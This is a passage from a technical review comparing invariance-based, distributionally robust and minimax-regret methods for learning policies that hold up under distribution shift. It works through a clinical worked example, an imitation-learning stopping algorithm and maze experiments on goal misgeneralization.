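|---|---|---|
| Control cost with 1,000 distracting observations, 2 training environments (lower is better) | 97.7 | 71.3 |
| The same, 10 training environments | 68.8 | 45.3 |
| Reward with grey keys, after training on red and green | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Doors opened at hinge friction 1.1, after training at 0 and 0.1 | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| Doors opened at hinge friction 1.5 | 78.2% | 81.0% |

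The gain is clear in the control problem, although a controller that could see the true state would have a cost of 32.1. With only 100 distracting observations, adding a layer to the standard policy worked better than the invariant method. With grey keys and at friction 1.5, the gain is smaller than the variation between runs of standard training. The success rate of standard training at friction 1.5 had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. At friction 1.1, the gain of 2.4 points is slightly larger than the standard deviation of 2.1 points.

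The two methods differed more in learned behaviour than in scores. The robot opens the door with a hook, and it learned to hook the handle in all five runs with the invariant method. In three of the five runs with standard training, it learned to push with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably when the hinge is stiff.

Sonar and colleagues aim to maximise the worst-case reward over all environments, but they do not prove a worst-case guarantee. These tests cover one new key colour and a few levels of friction.

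In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) study a learner that sees an expert's observations and actions but no rewards. They assume the expert acts only on features that behave the same way in every environment, and no hidden confounder affects the expert's actions. Their method tries to learn a summary of each observation that helps predict the next observation but can't be used to identify the environment. It also discourages actions that would lead to situations the expert rarely visited.

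The experiments covered four control tasks, each with two training environments and between one and 20 expert demonstrations per environment. In three tasks, the observations included extra variables that were copies of some of the real ones, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by a random factor between −1 and 1 in the test. In the fourth task, the training images were rotated 10 degrees to the left or right and the test images were upright. The invariant method consistently achieved higher reward than the alternatives in the test environments.

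Bica and colleagues also used intensive-care records to imitate clinicians' decisions about putting patients on a mechanical ventilator. They added an artificial variable that matched the clinician's decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test. Their policy agreed with the clinicians in 85.5% of test decisions, while eight alternatives agreed in 77% to 79%.

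This is good evidence that the method can discard a misleading variable. But the researchers built the shift to fit their assumptions, and agreement with clinicians does not measure how patients would fare. They give no error bound. The method also needs at least two training environments in which the irrelevant variables behave differently.

### Letting the policy stop

All these methods must choose an action even in situations unlike anything in their records. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, May 2026) lets an imitator stop instead. Its guarantee allows the dynamics to change in any way and by any amount between a training environment and a test environment.

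For this guarantee, the learner needs m complete records of an expert in the training environment, with states and actions, and n records of the same expert in the test environment, with states only. A company developing self-driving cars, for example, might have full data from its own fleet in one city and only dashcam footage from another. The guarantee therefore covers only the one new environment where the expert has already been recorded.

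For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate policy that agrees with all the expert's recorded actions.
2. Choose one of them as the base policy.
3. Use the test records to choose a small group of the others as validators.
4. Follow the base policy while all the validators agree with it, and stop at the first disagreement.

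The base policy may depart from the expert before any validator disagrees with it, but a small group of validators can make this unlikely. Suppose we draw 20 candidates at random and follow them along a recorded test run. At most one can be the first, without a tie, to disagree with the base policy, so by symmetry each has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being that candidate. If 19 of them serve as validators, the remaining candidate therefore disagrees before all of them at most 5% of the time. Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to turn this argument into a way of choosing validators at random that works for every remaining candidate, including the unknown expert.

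Let C be the largest possible total cost of a run and η the chosen tolerance for late stops. Apart from a computational error that can be made as small as desired, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of training-environment runs that stop early ≤ 2Z/m

extra cost before stopping in the test environment ≤ C(η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n).

The extra cost is relative to what the expert would incur if stopped by the same rule. Z equals (K + 1) log N + log(5/δ), where N is the number of candidate policies and K is the largest number of validators the algorithm may use. With 1,000 candidates, η = 0.1 and 95% confidence, K is 140 and Z is about 979. Given 20,000 records from each environment, the policy stops early in at most 10% of training-environment runs, and its extra cost in the test is at most 35% of C.

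These bounds depend on the number of steps in a run only through C and the number of candidates. Testing each step separately would multiply the number of records needed by the square of the run's length. The algorithm avoids this increase because only the first departure from the expert matters.

The result still relies on an invariance assumption, namely that the expert responds to each state in the same way in both environments. It also assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. Goel and colleagues relax both assumptions, which loosens the bounds. If the best candidate departs from the expert in up to 1% of runs in either environment, the bounds gain a term of about 10%, ignoring constants.

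Experts who act partly at random are harder to imitate, since two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. For these experts, the algorithm adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. To bring both the stopping rate and the relative extra cost down to ε, it needs a number of complete records proportional to 1/ε⁵, compared with 1/ε² for a predictable expert. At ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 records compared with 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goel and colleagues prove that even a one-step problem can require a number of records proportional to 1/ε³.

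The main drawback is that nothing limits how often the policy stops in the test environment. A policy that stops immediately on every run has no extra cost before stopping, but it is useless. Goel and colleagues bound the stopping rate when the expert's runs look similar in the two environments. Their bound includes the total variation distance between the two distributions of runs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

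That distance can be large even when novelty is rare at each step. Suppose a road condition absent from training has an independent 1% chance of appearing at each step in the test city. Over 100 steps it appears in 63% of runs, so the distance is at least 0.63 and the bound allows the policy to stop in at least that share of runs. The policy may stop less often, because it stops only if a validator disagrees about what to do.

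The cost bound above also ignores what happens after the policy stops, but a car that stops on a motorway is still in danger. Goel and colleagues therefore add a bound on the total cost when the expert takes over at that point, which ensures that the learner rarely hands over in a situation from which the expert cannot recover.

The researchers tested this handover in a simulated moon landing, using 30 expert records from a windless environment and 30 from a windy one. With a suitable threshold, the policy almost never handed over without wind but often did in the wind. Raising the threshold led to fewer handovers, but performance then approached that of the imitator flying alone. The theorem does not directly cover this experiment, because the researchers chose the three validators with a faster, approximate method.

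## When does another approach give a better worst case than invariance?

An invariant policy leaves out every variable whose relationship to the reward may change, even if the variable would help in every hospital that will use the policy. Other methods keep such variables and rely on different knowledge about the new environments.

### The price of ignoring a useful variable

In the worked example, the X₂ policy earns √(2/π), or about 0.80, at every k. The policy trained at k = 1 takes action 0 when X₂ + X₁/2 is positive, and earns √(2/π) · (2 + k)/√(k² + 5). For k above −2, it is therefore the better of the two when

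(2 + k)² > k² + 5.

The k² terms cancel, which leaves 4 + 4k > 5, or k > 1/4.

The same calculation works for a policy that gives X₁ any positive weight w and takes action 0 when X₂ + wX₁ is positive. This policy beats the X₂ policy exactly when k > w/2. So if the clinic knows that k is at least some positive number, then in every possible hospital, any positive weight below twice that number gives a higher reward than ignoring X₁.

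The table shows worst-case values for several ranges of k. The last column gives the highest worst-case value that any policy can have.

| Range of k | X₂ policy | Policy trained at k = 1 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.798 | 0.871 | 0.874 |
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.798 | 0.749 | 0.802 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.798 | 0.714 | 0.798 |
| −1 to 2 | 0.798 | 0.326 | 0.798 |

When k ranges from 0.5 to 2, the best choice is a weight of 0.4. That policy earns least at k = 0.5, and no other policy can earn more there, so no policy has a better worst case.

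The X₂ policy has the best worst case once the range includes k = 0, the confounding-removing environment. X₁ is pure noise there, so giving it a weight of w divides the reward by √(1 + w²). Using X₁ gives a better worst case over the range from 0.5 to 2 because that range contains no such environment, so the theorem that invariance is optimal does not apply.

However, leaving out k = 0 does not always make X₁ useful. Suppose the only two possible hospitals have k = 1 and k = −1. The contexts have the same distribution in both, and the expected payoff of action 0 is X₂ + X₁/2 in one and X₂ − X₁/2 in the other. The X₁ terms cancel when averaged over the two hospitals, so no policy can average more than 0.80. A policy's worst case cannot exceed its average, so it is also at most 0.80, and the X₂ policy is optimal even though both hospitals have confounding.

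Saengkyongam and colleagues acknowledge that a confounded variable can help in every environment if the shifts are mild, but they add that people may not know in practice how strong the shifts will be. For k between 0.5 and 2, using X₁ raises the worst-case value by less than 0.08, but if k turns out to be −1, the trained policy earns 0.47 less than the X₂ policy.

The case for X₁ is stronger if the clinic cares about regret. At k = 2, the X₂ policy falls 0.27 short of the best possible reward, while the trained policy's regret stays below 0.01 for every k from 0.5 to 2.

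### Guarding against every nearby distribution

A clinic may have no limits on k but still believe that new hospitals will not differ too much from the training ones. Distributionally robust policy learning expresses this belief as a set of environments containing every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set.

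The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the training distribution and Q is another one, the divergence of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = average under Q of log(Q's density / P's density).

The divergence of Q from P is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as Q puts more probability on outcomes that are rare under P. The distributions with a divergence of at most δ from P form a ball of radius δ around P. Unlike the search for invariant sets, this method can work with a single training environment.

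Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, study contextual bandits in which the mix of patients stays the same but the rewards for a given context may change. The robust value of a policy is then

average over training contexts x of [inf over Q in the ball around P of the expected reward of the policy's action, given x].

If the reward of an action in some context is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the worst-case mean is μ − σ√(2δ). Suppose treatment A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and treatment B has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At δ = 0.1, the worst-case means are 0.46 for A and 0.38 for B. An ordinary learner would choose B, and a robust learner would choose A because its results vary less.

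In the worked example, this kind of robustness doesn't change the best policy. If U is the only source of noise, both actions have a standard deviation of √0.5 in every context at k = 1, so the penalty is √δ for either action. Wang and colleagues consider policies that pick one action for each context, and the best of these at any radius still takes action 0 when X₂ + X₁/2 is positive. This is the ordinary trained policy, which earns −0.21 at k = −3.

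### How many records robust learning needs

The infimum is taken over infinitely many distributions, but it equals the solution of a simpler problem with two unknowns for each context and action. Wang and colleagues estimate these unknowns and then correct the estimated value of the policy, much as the doubly robust test for effect-invariance corrects estimated treatment effects. The recorded policy must have given every action at least some minimum probability in every context, and no hidden variable may have influenced both the recorded action and its reward.

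They prove that, with high probability and enough records, the learned policy's robust value is below the best in the chosen class by at most a constant times

κ/√n.

Here n is the number of records and κ measures how many substantially different policies the class contains. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate in general.

The bound has large constants. One term is 65/√n, where n is the number of records, multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem. Even if that factor were 1, the bound would be vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1 unless n exceeded 4,225.

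In a simulation with three actions, 19,500 records and δ = 0.1, the method had a robust value of 0.168, compared with 0.062 for an earlier method from *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020). The earlier method also guards against changes in the mix of patients, which did not occur here, so it was more conservative than necessary. The difference was smaller in a less artificial comparison, which used 100 test sets with randomly perturbed rewards. The lowest average reward was 0.217 for the method and 0.202 for the earlier one.

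### When only the mix of patients changes

In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (2026) instead puts the ball around the distribution of contexts and holds the effect of treatment in each context fixed. The aim is to maximise how much a policy outperforms one that makes the opposite choice for every patient, under the worst mix of patients within radius ρ.

If the treatment effect for each context is the same in every environment, the full context is an effect-invariant set, and treating exactly the patients who benefit is the best policy for every mix of patients. Robust learning can target a different policy only if the clinic restricts itself to simpler policies, such as a decision tree with two levels of questions.

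Mandal's first bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of parameters in a policy. It also includes the product of the errors in estimating outcomes and treatment probabilities. If each error shrinks like n^(−1/4), their product shrinks like 1/√n and does not slow the overall rate. The bound's constant grows with the radius ρ. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it includes a factor of e^ρ, which is about 1.5 at ρ = 0.4 and 148 at ρ = 5.

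Mandal's second bound shrinks faster when few patients have an effect close to zero. Suppose the share of patients whose effect is within t of zero is at most proportional to t^α. The shortfall then shrinks like

n^(−(1 + α)/(2 + α)),

again ignoring logarithms and provided that the estimation errors shrink quickly enough. With α = 1 and 10,000 records, this is about 0.002, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n. Patients with effects near zero are the hardest to classify, so having fewer of them makes learning easier.

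The faster rate requires the policy class to contain the policy that treats exactly the patients with a positive effect. This assumption makes the rate less relevant to the worst case, because that policy is best for every mix of patients and an ordinary learner with unlimited data would also find it.

Mandal tested the method on simulated data modelled on a welfare-to-work programme in California. In the three training counties, job training helped more educated people most. Mandal reversed this relationship in the three test counties. For a person of average age with two years more education than average, the simulated effect of training on the chance of employment was +0.36 in Riverside, a training county, and −0.17 in Alameda, a test county.

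One version of the method guards against poor results in any subgroup making up at least 30% of the population. It did significantly better than ordinary learning in test counties such as Alameda and Butte, perhaps because its policies relied less on education. This result is encouraging, but the theorems do not explain it because they assume that treatment effects stay fixed, whereas the experiment reversed them.

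Mandal also analyses a ball over the proportions of m known groups, with a bound that grows like √(m log m/n). If the groups are hospitals, this protects against a new mixture of the training hospitals. The guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of hospital, because no mixture of hospitals with k = 1 and k = 2 behaves like one with k = −3.

### Choosing the radius

The theorems don't specify the radius δ, so the user has to choose it. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a small δ gives almost no protection and a large one makes the policy too conservative.

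*Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* describes two checks, illustrated with voting data from many cities. The first sets aside 20% of the cities and estimates how far their distribution diverges from that of the other 80%. The second trains policies at several radii and compares their robust values at one fixed radius. When that fixed radius was 0.2, the non-robust policy did badly, and the values improved as the training radius increased, then levelled off above about 0.2.

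Both checks use only training cities. If every training hospital has k = 1, the estimated divergence between them is close to 0, whatever values k takes elsewhere.

A large radius does not solve the problem either. When k changes from 1 to −1 in the worked example, the reward distribution of a patient with X₁ = x moves by a divergence of x². At δ = 0.2, the ball covers this change only for patients with X₁ between −0.45 and 0.45, about a quarter of them, and no finite radius covers it for every patient.

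A ball of radius 2 over contexts and rewards together is large enough to include the whole hospital with k = −1, because the average of X₁² is 2. But that ball also contains many distributions that no change in k could produce. The worst expected reward within it is about −0.85 for the trained policy and −1.45 for the X₂ policy. A robust learner comparing the two would therefore choose the trained policy, even though it earns 0.33 at k = −1 and the X₂ policy earns 0.80.

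A distance limits the size of a shift but not its direction. Anchor regression uses the training environments to determine the directions of shifts. Invariance allows shifts of any size as long as they do not change certain relationships.

### Training on the environments with the most regret

If developers can generate environments, they can search for bad cases during training. Minimax regret training does this for sequential decisions. A second algorithm, called the adversary, selects the environments where the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy then trains on them.

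Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this method against goal misgeneralization, in which a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that coincided with the true goal in training. Each environment is a level, such as a maze with particular positions for the walls and cheese. A level is revealing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible reward for the true goal. In the other levels considered here, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

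Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward. If revealing levels make up at most a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the proxy goal, as in the earlier maze example, can come within ε of the best average training reward. If revealing levels make up a share b of later use, such a policy can fall more than bC short of the best average reward there. When C = 0.8 and later use consists only of revealing levels, the shortfall can exceed 0.8 on a scale where total rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on the learning algorithm.

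By the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible earns within ε of the best average reward under every distribution over the levels. This includes distributions made up entirely of revealing levels.

Because the policy can observe which level it is in, one policy can act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average under any distribution over levels. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best under every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε. If the adversary finds the worst levels only approximately, its error is added to ε.

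The guarantee is weaker when the policy's inputs don't reveal the level. Suppose the levels in the worked example are k = 1 and k = −1, and the policy's inputs are X₁ and X₂ but not k. The best policy for each level earns 0.98 on that level, but no single policy can average more than 0.80 over the two. The smallest worst-case regret is therefore about 0.18. If every later hospital has k = 1, the theorem for this case guarantees only that a policy earns within 0.18 + ε of what it could have earned.

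### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three tasks in which a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of revealing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the policies almost entirely on revealing levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour.

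| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Revealing levels needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the policies still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in revealing ones, so they had learned to navigate, but towards the wrong goal.

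The researchers compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. One keeps a list of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also randomly edits these levels to create similar ones. In the corner task, both regret-based methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were revealing, while ordinary training needed 10%.

Estimating regret requires estimating the best possible reward in a level. A practical estimate is the highest reward the policy has achieved there. An exact solver can compute the best possible reward for small mazes, but no such solver is available for most real problems. With the exact solver, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every positive share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

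In the dish task, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training gave less protection than most regret-based methods achieved within 200 million steps.

The regret-based methods also failed in several ways. Each of the less advanced ones learned the proxy goal when the share of revealing levels fell below some threshold. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one, so the adversary could not find any revealing levels if training started with none. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could succeed even with an initial share of zero. Maps of performance in the corner task also showed particular cheese positions where a trained policy still did badly.

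In the keys task, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Revealing levels have ten keys but only three chests, so a policy rarely achieves a high reward in them by chance. The highest reward so far is then lower than the highest possible reward, so a level's regret appears low even when it is high. As a result, the adversary selected too few revealing levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that looks for levels with the lowest reward rather than the highest regret, which corresponds to maximising worst-case value, the criterion in the invariance theorems. This approach failed even in ordinary levels. In the corner task, usually about 80% of the levels on the adversary's list were unsolvable because walls separated the mouse from the cheese, compared with only about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. Every policy earns 0 in an unsolvable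 maze, so the policy learns nothing from it. Regret is also 0 in these levels, so the regret-based methods quickly discarded them.

### What the regret guarantee assumes

The second theorem covers any shift within the space of levels, so its guarantee depends on what that space contains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on revealing levels once the adversary identifies them. The developers do not need to know the proxy goal or recognise those levels in advance.

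This is plausible for mazes and for some robots with good simulators, but much harder for hospitals. A simulated hospital needs equations for how patients respond to treatment, and its designers have to choose the range of k. If the simulator only produces values between 0.5 and 2, low regret in all of its levels does not guarantee low regret at k = −1.

The rewards in revealing levels must also be correct. Suppose the designers of a maze mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner whenever the cheese was elsewhere. The adversary would find the levels where the policy went to the cheese, and training would then teach the policy to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that reward functions may well be wrong in such unusual cases, and they leave to future work how to train when the true goal is uncertain there.

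### Comparing the three approaches

| | Invariance | Distributionally robust learning | Minimax regret training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must know about test environments | Which relationships stay fixed, or enough varied training environments to find them | How far the distribution can move | How to generate all the relevant levels, with correct rewards |
| What the theory guarantees | At least the reward of the best fixed action in every environment, and the best worst-case value if confounding-removing counterparts exist | Close to the best worst-case value within the ball, among the policies in a chosen class | Regret close to 0 in every level, if the policy can observe the level |
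| When the guarantee loses its value | The only invariant set is empty, or environments can lower every policy's reward without limit | The radius is so large that the worst-case reward is the lowest possible | The adversary misses levels with high regret, or the policy cannot tell levels apart |

Robust learning's guarantee can become vacuous at a small radius δ. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of patients in training, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The guaranteed success rate is 38% at δ = 0.1 and 29% at δ = 0.2. It reaches 0 at δ = log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, because the ball then includes a hospital where the treatment always fails.

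The minimax regret guarantee is vacuous once the training error and the adversary's error add up to 1. A single overlooked level where the policy has a regret of 1 is enough to make it vacuous. The experiment with keys and chests shows how this might happen in practice, since the adversary relied on regret estimates that were too low in the levels that mattered.

In the worked example, the best choice depends on what the clinic knows about k. If earlier studies establish that k lies between 0.5 and 2, the clinic should give X₁ a weight of 0.4, which guarantees 0.87. If each hospital's k is observable and an accurate simulator covers values down to −3, minimax regret training can produce a policy that reverses the sign of X₁ where necessary and earns about 1.10 at k = −3. A clinic that knows only that k may vary in either direction should use X₂ alone and accept 0.80.
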